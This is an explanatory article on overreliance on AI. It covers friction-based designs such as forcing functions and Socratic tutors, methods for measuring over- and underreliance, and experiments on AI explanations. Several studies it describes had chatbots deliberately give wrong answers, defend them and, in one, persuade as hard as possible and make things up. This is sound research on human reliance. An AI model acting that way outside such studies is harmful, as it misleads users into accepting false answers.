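# Socratic questions and added friction against overreliance on AI, and why users get round them

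## What overreliance is and how designers try to slow users down

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or giving the system work that users needed to do themselves. Psychologists and engineers studied the same failure in automated equipment long before chatbots existed, and designers of AI products now try to prevent it. Some give the user more information, usually an explanation of the answer. Others add friction, which means deliberately making an otherwise effortless interaction harder, slower or more restricted. The user may have to wait, commit to an answer first, reply to a question, or work from hints.

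### One wrong answer, and four ways to interrupt it

A 60-year-old man consulted ChatGPT before changing his diet, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. Three months later he was in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. He had bromism, a syndrome caused by chronic overexposure to bromide, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was written without access to the chat log, so the exact question and any caveats in the reply are unknown. Even so, the case shows where a designer could have intervened.

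If the suggestion had come with an explanation that named a use, such as an industrial process in which bromide can replace chloride, he might have noticed that the substitution wasn't meant for food. But an explanation based only on the chemical similarity of the two salts could have made the advice more convincing.

A forced pause would have delayed the answer by half a minute, or required him to write down what he expected from the change before he could read on. The pause would not have told him anything about bromide's toxicity, so it would have helped only if he had used the time to look bromide up.

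If the chatbot had used Socratic questions, it would have asked what he wanted the substitute for and how he would check that a compound is safe to eat every day. His reply might have revealed the key fact that he meant to eat it.

A chatbot that withheld the answer would not have named a compound, and might have pointed him to a dietitian. But this man was willing to order a chemical online, and opening a second chatbot takes less effort. Switching chatbots this way is a workaround, which means anything a user does to satisfy, switch off or escape friction without doing the thinking the designer wanted.

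A cognitive forcing function is friction at the moment of decision that makes the person reason, for instance by requiring an answer before the AI's suggestion appears. A guardrailed tutor is an AI tutor instructed to give hints and questions but not solutions. Socratic prompting means that the AI asks the user questions instead of stating the answer. For example, the Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) tested one version of its chatbot with instructions to encourage reflection and give no answers. Socratic prompting can also mean that a person writes a series of questions to lead a model through a problem, but here it refers to the AI questioning the user.

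Explanations serve the same purpose as these devices but work differently. A good explanation reduces the effort needed to check whether an AI answer is right, while friction mostly leaves that effort unchanged and makes the check harder to skip.

### What counts as overreliance

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole in it has overrelied, even if she doesn't trust the tool much. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of what they did.

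The opposite error is underreliance, which means rejecting an AI system's output when it is right. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, place the two errors in a grid:

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct reliance on the AI | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Correct reliance on oneself |

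The grid helps in judging interventions because a warning that only makes people suspicious will move them to the right in both rows. This reduces overreliance but increases underreliance, so the user may be no better off.

Defining overreliance as accepting wrong AI output also has limits. A chatbot's answer is often partly right, and many questions put to chatbots have no agreed answer. Accepting a wrong output can also be reasonable. Passi and colleagues borrow an example from the researchers Fok and Weld, in which a person who is right 60% of the time takes advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and the AI happens to err. Judged by the outcome, the person relied inappropriately, but accepting the advice was sensible given what they could have expected. Most experiments judge reliance by the outcome, so they count some reasonable decisions as overreliance.

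### A better decision now, or more skill later

A student who copies a correct solution from a chatbot has overrelied if the homework was meant to teach her something, because she needed to do the work herself. Her case still falls in the top left cell of the grid, which counts as no error, because the solution was correct. Studies often mix the two goals of getting a correct answer and learning.

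Designers can aim for a better decision now or more skill later. The first goal suits a doctor reading a scan or a person choosing a salt substitute, and designers can test it by checking whether the person decides well with the AI. Checking for more skill requires a later test without the AI. The same design can help with one goal and harm the other. A tutor with guardrails may lower a student's homework marks but raise their exam result. An assistant that gives correct answers at once improves today's work, but may leave the user less able to do it alone.

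Ibrahim and colleagues similarly distinguish overreliance in a single instance from overdependence, a lasting habit of substituting the system for one's own judgment. Either can occur without the other, and both can erode skill. Some of that erosion is harmless. Few people mind that calculators have slowed their mental arithmetic, since the skill is narrow and the calculator is reliable. The worry about chatbots is that people use them for writing, reasoning and judgment, and need those same abilities to notice when the chatbot is wrong.

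Gaps in understanding can lead students to rely more on AI. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of how software engineering students experience their reliance on AI, describes two participants who got stuck and turned to AI even more instead of repairing their own understanding. Students who had stopped evaluating its output felt ashamed of relying on it and frustrated when it was confidently wrong. In the study's interpretation, these feelings left them with less reason to break the habit. These accounts show how students experience this cycle, but not how many fall into it.

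### Fast thinking, slow thinking and forcing functions

Most of these interventions rest on the two-process account of thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In this account, people reach answers either quickly and automatically (System 1) or slowly and with effort (System 2). Gideon Nave of the Wharton School illustrates the difference with arithmetic in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026). Adding two and two is effortless, but multiplying 1,347 by 12 takes work that many people would rather not do unless someone paid them.

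The Cognitive Reflection Test exploits the gap between the two. Its best-known question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The answer is five cents, but ten cents comes to mind immediately. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Almost any adult can do that check, but many don't because nothing prompts them to.

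Slow thinking tends to start when something is at stake, when two thoughts conflict, or when confidence is low. A chatbot's fluent answer can remove the last two triggers because it is complete and sounds sure. Designers add friction to try to restore a trigger. People differ in how much prompting they need, and researchers often measure this with the Need for Cognition scale, a questionnaire on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

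Medicine used forcing functions before AI designers did. A forcing function, a term from engineering, is a feature that blocks the next step until the user has done something. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry applied the idea to diagnostic errors in the early 2000s. A checklist makes a team confirm each item before proceeding. A diagnostic time-out makes a doctor stop before settling on a diagnosis and ask what else could explain the symptoms. In 2021, researchers began testing forcing functions on people who take advice from an AI.

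Critics of the two-process account consider the split into two systems too simple. A more practical reason for designers to be cautious is that, even without AI, experiments that encourage slow thinking have produced small and inconsistent gains, while hurrying people does clearer harm. A pause gives people time to think, but some will just wait for it to end.

### How often people accept wrong answers

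The most direct recent evidence comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Nave and his Wharton colleague Steven Shaw (2026). In the first of three experiments, they gave 359 people seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. 121 people worked alone, and the other 238 had a ChatGPT window beside each puzzle that they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each time with a short rationale.

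People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, so they did worse with a wrong chatbot than with none. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who had faced more of its errors.

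The 79.8% figure overstates the harm. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the intuitive one, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have given the same answer without it. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If anything, it understates the harm to people who consult the chatbot, because it includes puzzles people answered without opening the chat. In the second experiment, participants without a time limit who used the chat at least twice got only 20.4% right where it was wrong. However, they chose to use it that often, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

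Shaw and Nave call the pattern cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates a task but keeps thinking, as with a calculator. Across the three experiments, which had 1,372 participants, when the chatbot was wrong, people who consulted it followed its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected the answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and in the remaining cases they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. People who trusted AI more surrendered more often, and people high in Need for Cognition surrendered less often. The label goes slightly beyond the data, because the experiments recorded answers and not thoughts, so a participant who weighed the chatbot's rationale and found it persuasive counts as having surrendered.

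How often people surrendered depended on the circumstances. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, against 20.0% in the comparison group. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, but two later papers help to do so.

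Financial incentives alone seem to do little to reduce overreliance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, which their chatbot almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, participants without AI declined 44% of the time, while those who could ask the chatbot declined 3% of the time. In another, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 but reduced correct answers from 28% to 10%. When the researchers paid 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and repeated these terms before every question, people with AI still declined only 8% of the time, up from 2%.

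The researchers chose those questions to make the chatbot fail, and newer models answered many of them correctly. The same holds for the planted errors in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. These experiments measure what people do when an AI is wrong, not how often it is wrong outside the laboratory, which depends on the model and the question.

Feedback appears to matter more than money. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted advice from the AI that was always right 67% of the time and from the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, participants accepted the always-wrong AI's advice 48% of the time, and they accepted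 the always-right AI's advice no more often, at 38%. The AI was told to be as persuasive as possible and was allowed to make things up, so an ordinary assistant would probably mislead fewer people.

The finding about feedback is harder for designers to apply. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and that they may find out late or never whether a diet, an investment or a career move was a good choice. The man who bought sodium bromide got no feedback until he was in hospital three months later.

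## How to measure overreliance and test an intervention

Outside the laboratory, researchers often cannot tell which of a chatbot's answers are wrong, so in most experiments they decide in advance which answers will be wrong. They randomly assign people to use the AI with or without the intervention, and record their answers before and after they see its advice.

### Planting errors

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. The researchers had prepared a right and a wrong answer to every question. They showed each person three of each, choosing at random which questions came with a wrong answer. If the wrong answers had always fallen on the hardest questions, the researchers could not have separated the effect of bad advice from that of question difficulty.

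Planted errors have to be believable, which is getting harder as models improve. Yazan and colleagues wanted to use questions from an existing collection that chatbots had answered badly, but newer models got most of them right, so they wrote five of their six questions themselves. They took the wrong answers from common misleading web search results. One question asked which non-primate animals first showed that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the planted one was Asian elephants, the subject of a later study that became more famous. After each question, participants had to say which option the chatbot had chosen, because a person who never read the advice cannot have relied on it.

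The task also has to make people engage with the AI. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) first asked people to judge whether a claim was true, with an AI verdict and two source documents on the screen. In early sessions, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. For the main experiment, the researchers instead asked 208 participants to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. This choice records reliance directly, but people who choose more research have not yet made a decision that can be marked right or wrong.

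### Recording answers before and after the advice

If people answer once alone and again after seeing the advice, four combinations show what the advice did:

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on oneself |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |

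*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a user's first answer already matches the AI's, their final answer can't be used to measure reliance. Shaw and Nave's 79.8% figure overstated the harm for this reason.

Researchers summarise the table with two shares. Relative self-reliance is the share of people who keep their answer, among those who start with the right answer and get wrong advice. Relative AI reliance is the share who switch to the right answer, among those who start with a wrong answer and get right advice. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the AI's number as a fraction of the distance between it and their first estimate. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

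Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 of them asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. Answering first is itself a cognitive forcing function, so a trial of friction that requires it of everyone also adds friction for its comparison group. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that people may cling to their first answer and that many real decisions don't include one.

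The alternative is to show the AI's answer immediately and have a separate group work without AI, as Shaw and Nave did. This shows how people would have done on average without the AI, but not what any one person would have answered.

### Overreliance, underreliance and accuracy

Three formulas cover most of what a designer needs:

- Overreliance rate = wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers
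- Underreliance rate = right AI answers rejected ÷ all right AI answers
- Final accuracy = (right AI answers accepted + rejections that end in a right answer) ÷ all decisions

The share of AI answers that people accept is not enough by itself to measure overreliance. Suppose an AI answers two out of three questions correctly and a person accepts two of its answers. They get all three right if they accept both correct answers and fix the wrong one, but only one right if they accept the wrong answer and overrule a correct one. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) uses the same proportions to show that accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100% at the same acceptance rate.

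An invented example shows how the three rates fit together. People make 200 decisions with an AI that is right on 160 of them. Rejecting an answer means setting it aside and working the problem out, and people who do this are right 60% of the time, whether or not the AI was. (They can reject a right answer and still arrive at it themselves.)

| | Without friction | With friction |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted, of 160 | 152 | 140 |
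| Wrong AI answers accepted, of 40 | 28 | 16 |
| AI answers rejected | 20 | 44 |
| Rejections that end in a right answer | 12 | 26.4 |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 40% |
| Underreliance rate | 5% | 12.5% |
| Final accuracy | 82% | 83.2% |

Overreliance falls by 30 percentage points, but accuracy rises by only 1.2. One reason is that the AI is wrong on only 40 of the 200 decisions, so the 30-point fall means that people reject 12 more wrong answers. They then get only 60% of those 12 decisions right, a gain of 7.2 correct decisions. Friction also makes them reject 12 more right answers, and they get 40% of these decisions wrong, a loss of 4.8. The net gain is 2.4 correct decisions in 200, or 1.2 percentage points.

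The gain would disappear on a yes-or-no question, where rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the opposite one. If each group accepted the same answers as before, friction would correct 12 errors and cause 12 new ones, and accuracy would be 82% in both groups.

The result also depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. The next table keeps people's behaviour the same as in the example and changes only the AI:

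| AI is right on | Accuracy without friction | Accuracy with friction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of decisions | 58% | 65.5% |
| 80% of decisions | 82% | 83.2% |
| 90% of decisions | 90% | 89.1% |

The same friction raises accuracy by 7.5 points with a poor AI but lowers it by 0.9 points with a good one. The gain falls to zero when the AI is right about 86% of the time. Experiments with planted errors often make the AI wrong on half the questions, as Yazan and colleagues did, so their accuracy gains will usually be larger than those in a product with a better model. A designer can redo the calculation with the product's own error rate, but the result will only be approximate. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people come to overrely on automation that performs well and underrely on automation that often fails, so the rates of overreliance and underreliance will also change.

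Small gains in accuracy are also hard to detect. With 200 decisions in each group, a fall in overreliance from 70% to 40% would probably be statistically significant, but a rise in accuracy from 82% to 83.2% would not. A trial would need more than 15,000 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Several answers from one person are not independent, so the number of people matters more than the number of answers. If a small experiment finds a clear fall in overreliance but no significant change in accuracy, accuracy may still have changed.

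A trial should report accuracy, overreliance and underreliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy and 13 an overreliance rate, but only 8 reported an underreliance rate. Ten reported relative AI reliance, which partly overlaps with underreliance. Schoeffer and colleagues explain that when researchers report accuracy alone, two interventions can look equally good even though one makes people overrule the AI more often and the other makes them overrule it less.

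It also helps to know how much improvement was possible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with the best anyone could achieve by combining their own predictions with the AI's.

### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people how much they trust the AI is easier than planting errors, but trust mostly predicts whether people accept advice, not whether they accept the right advice. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out, so trust did not predict accuracy across all the questions.

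Trust also doesn't always predict reliance. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because AI was socially easier to ask. Lowering these students' trust in AI further might not change how much they relied on it.

Even when ratings correlate with behaviour, the correlation can be weak. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.22 between overreliance and a questionnaire on how people related to the AI, which included questions about trust. The questionnaire therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in overreliance.

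Trust scales are still useful for measuring trust itself. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, describes a three-item scale whose scores changed with how trustworthy a system was and predicted whether people intended to rely on it. But according to the review, a high or low score alone doesn't show good judgment.

### Inferring overreliance from what people do on screen

The formulas assume a single answer that people accept or reject. But in a chatbot conversation, people may ask several times, keep one paragraph and rewrite another. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final version, and tracking its influence from turn to turn. Some researchers now look for signs of overreliance in people's clicks and keystrokes.

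Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged 77 participants recruited from two universities as they worked with a chatbot on three tasks. The participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers told the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, make 11 errors about the article and 20 about the trip, and defend these answers if a participant objected. For the summary and the trip, a participant's overreliance score was the share of planted errors left in the finished work. For the ranking, the score was how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it.

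The researchers cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar stretches. Of the 154 groups it found, 54 passed their checks on held-out data, and 18 of those went with clearly high or low overreliance. They describe five patterns:

- **Copying and pasting.** While planning the trip, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
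- **Reading the task first.** Some people began by scrolling through the task page without touching the chatbot. This never appeared in groups with high overreliance.
- **Going back to the chatbot.** In the ranking task, people with high overreliance returned to the chatbot for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.
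- **Rough or fine editing.** In the summary task, people with high overreliance scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks, while people with low overreliance changed particular words and sentences.
- **Hesitating, then giving in.** Nine people paused over the ranking, questioned the chatbot and ended up accepting its answer. One participant reported arguing with it and being convinced.

These patterns could help a designer add friction only where someone seems to need it, but the study doesn't show that they can detect overreliance as it happens. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data for a predictive model. Their 15-minute limits could also have caused some of the hurried copying. In addition, a participant who left out a sentence to save space would score the same as one who noticed the error in it.

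Visible effort does not always lead to better answers. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages 199 participants opened while answering six questions. Eighty-two consulted pages other than AI tools on every question and 63 did so on none, but visiting more of these pages did not predict accuracy. A designer who measures success by source clicks may therefore be counting checks that do not improve users' answers.

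### Measuring scrutiny in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined real conversations rather than those of laboratory participants, who know they are being studied. They drew 489,283 exchanges from two collections, one of chats that people had shared publicly and one of chats they had agreed to contribute. Each exchange was an AI answer and the user's next message. A language model sorted the users' replies into accepting, checking, challenging and not relevant. Checking meant asking for a source or confirmation, and challenging meant disputing or correcting the answer.

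Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 exchanges where they were replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, the top tenth had a rate of checking or challenging of about 71% or more. Conversations that opened with a request for technical help were more likely to fall in that tenth (14.0%) than those that opened with a writing task (5.2%).

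Few of the answers gave users much to check. Only 1.33% contained a written web address, though software classified 31.9% as appealing to research, experts or another outside authority. After correcting for the software's errors, Biswas and Lin put the second figure nearer 21%.

The remaining 71.3% of replies can't be read as an overreliance rate, because the transcripts don't show whether the AI was right, and most of the answers that people accepted may have been correct. A user who checked a claim on another website and then continued the conversation counts as accepting, and one who copied the answer and left isn't counted, because the count needs a next message. One human reviewer agreed with the software on 89% of the replies it had labelled as checking and 92% of those it had labelled as challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies it missed.

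A product team could still use the scrutiny rate to see whether an intervention changes how people respond, but the rate would count people as scrutinising answers even if they questioned the chatbot and then gave in, as some of Liu and colleagues' participants did. To find out whether the intervention helps, the team would also have to check a random sample of the answers for errors and see whether users caught them.

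### When to test people without the AI

None of these measures can show whether people learned anything. That requires a later test without the AI. Tutors and training for new staff need such a test, and so does any tool whose users must be able to catch its errors or manage when it is unavailable.

Everyone should take the same test, without access to chatbots, on new problems that require the skill they practised. Delaying the test by days or weeks helps to separate lasting learning from memory of a particular solution. A comparison group that practises without any AI is also useful, because without one a trial can show that a guardrailed tutor does less harm than an ordinary chatbot, but not whether students would have learned more from the textbook.

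Asking people whether they learned is no substitute for measuring what they learned. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* reports no correlation between how much people learned and how competent they felt.

### Counting everyone assigned

Nearly everyone in a laboratory study uses the tool they are given, but many people in a school or company will ignore a slower tool or stop using it. Those who keep using it are unlikely to be typical.

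Suppose a school randomly assigns 100 students to a guardrailed tutor and 100 to an ordinary chatbot, and students learn equally well with either. In each group, 40 keen students score 80 on the unaided test and the other 60 score 60, so both groups average 68. Only the keen students keep using the tutor. If the school compares those 40 with the whole chatbot group, the tutor seems to add 12 points. Comparing everyone assigned to each tool gives the true difference of zero.

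An intention-to-treat analysis compares people by the group they were assigned to, even if they stopped using the tool. The tool's own logs won't contain later results for people who stopped, so the outcome should come from an exam or a work record.

Excluding people after assignment can cause the same problem. Yazan and colleagues removed participants who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. This is a common way to screen out careless respondents, but it may also remove the clearest cases of overreliance. In a trial of friction, the rule would remove more people from the group without friction, where fast acceptance is easiest, and make the intervention look weaker than it is.

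People who leave before being assigned to a group don't distort the comparison between groups, but they do limit who the result applies to. Most people who opened the survey by Yazan and colleagues left after the introduction, apparently because continuing meant installing the tracking extension, so the findings describe people willing to have their browsing recorded.

Counting everyone assigned the tool, including those who never use it, measures the effect of offering it, which can be much smaller than the effect of using it. If 40% of students use a tutor that raises their scores by 10 points, the average for the whole group rises by 4. Dividing 4 by 0.4 gives the 10-point effect of using the tutor, but only if being assigned it changed nothing for the other 60%. That assumption is risky when the tutor adds friction, because a student who gives up on a tutor that offers only hints may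 go to another chatbot for the full solution and learn less than if the school had never introduced the tutor.

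## When explanations reduce overreliance and when they do not

Explanations once seemed like a natural remedy for overreliance, because users could reject an AI's answer if they noticed that the reasons for it made no sense. Early experiments seemed to support this, because people usually made better decisions with an AI that explained its answers than they did alone.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed those experiments and found that the AI would nearly always have done better without the human. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, which was right 87.0% of the time by itself. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them find any of its errors.

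### A fairer test

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who worked with it saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For most reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences written by a researcher.

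Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right, those who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words got 88%. On both the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

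The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its reasons did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of its errors were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned the right answer after each review. They may have noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and begun to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried explanations that changed with the AI's confidence. When its confidence was high, participants saw only the case for its answer. When its confidence was low, they also saw the case for the alternative. Participants then agreed with the low-confidence answers less often, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to spot the AI's high-confidence errors and, after rejecting a doubtful answer, find the right one.

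### Why people skip the check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice rather than a fixed weakness of human thinking. People weigh the effort and likely benefit of doing the task alone, checking the AI's answer, or simply accepting it. Accepting takes almost no effort, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

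In a simple version of this account, checking is worthwhile when:

- Cost of checking < chance that the AI is wrong × chance that a check then leads to the right answer × value of a right answer

Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check always leads to the right answer, and a right answer earns 50 cents. Checking is worthwhile if the person would do it for less than 10 cents. If a right answer earns one cent, the limit falls to a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone would find it worthwhile to check. Checking also has to be easier than doing the task from scratch, or the person may as well ignore the AI.

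People don't do this calculation in their heads, and they rarely know the AI's error rate. But it shows how an accurate explanation can fail to reduce overreliance. If verifying the explanation takes as much effort as answering the question, the explanation hasn't made checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this happened in the experiments by Bansal's team, where people could easily judge a beer review without help and an LSAT argument was hard to follow.

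### Testing the account with mazes

The researchers tested their account in five experiments with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the correct one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its choice, while others also saw a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

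The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Among people who were not shown a highlighted path, overreliance was higher on mazes 25 squares wide than on mazes 10 squares wide. The highlighted path made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance on mazes 50 squares wide and seems to have raised accuracy there too. Tracing the AI's path is about as quick as finding the exit in a small maze, but much easier than searching for it in a large one.

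The second experiment replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information, but the reader had to work out each step on the maze. People who got written directions overrelied more than people who saw the line, and no less than people who got no explanation.

A third, exploratory experiment made the AI's errors easier to see. In one version the line turned blue where it had crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this never accepted a wrong answer. In another the line stopped at the wall, and the 16 people who saw this overrelied less than people who saw no line, but not clearly less than people who saw the full line.

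In the fourth maze experiment, 114 people worked on the largest mazes, earning 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied less when the bonus was higher, though the highlighted path made a bigger difference than the money did. But paying people had little effect in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, perhaps because their participants could only guess at details of films or decline to answer, whereas anyone can check a maze with enough effort.

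The last experiment measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. The 76 participants chose repeatedly between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer for solving one with an explanation. The lower amount changed after each choice until the two options seemed equally good. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

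The maze tasks were unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible fault and participants had practised with the AI and learned which of its answers were wrong. Explanations of medical or legal advice can be wrong without a visible fault. Still, the experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance without added friction. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared forcing functions with plain explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the forcing functions reduced overreliance by making the AI's answers take more effort to accept, rather than by making them easier to check.

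### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent case for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects people by giving 308 participants eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a prepared response from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. The response contained an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

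| Response | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether its answer was right or wrong. Without explanations, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to write a follow-up question. When the AI was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3% of people who saw only its answer wrote one, compared with 27.6% of those who also saw an explanation.

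Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared two forms of explanation on a quicker task. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Participants saw GPT-4's verdict, which was right 80% of the time, either alone or with written reasoning, highlighted phrases or both. Written reasoning increased overreliance. Among the tutors, for example, it rose from 66.0% with the verdict alone to 75.0% with reasoning. Highlighting had no significant effect. These rates overstate the harm, since the tutors got about half of the same kind of items wrong without AI.

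Neither format significantly changed accuracy, and both slowed tutors down, from 6.7 seconds per item without the AI to 10.3 seconds with its reasoning and 11.1 seconds with highlighting. An explanation can't make checking worthwhile if using it takes longer than doing the task without the AI. The highlighting marked phrases that GPT-4 classified as good praise, so unlike the line in the mazes, it did not show where GPT-4 had gone wrong.

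The other extreme is tasks that users cannot do at all. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited 125 high-school graduates and showed them an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
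|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only weakly. People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was the same as that of people who saw the arguments for and against, at 60.4%. Each format had only 25 participants, who together made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the fall in the share accepted from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance. No format raised accuracy far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

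### Making errors visible

Some wrong explanations contain a fault that a reader can see. Of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. One followed a "yes" to a question about Brazil's share of its continent's population with figures that put the share below half (about 213 million out of about 430 million). People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

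This is the language-model equivalent of a maze path that goes through a wall, but most people missed or ignored it. The comparison is also based on three questions that the researchers did not choose at random. They suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, which would resemble the blue line in the mazes, but they did not test this.

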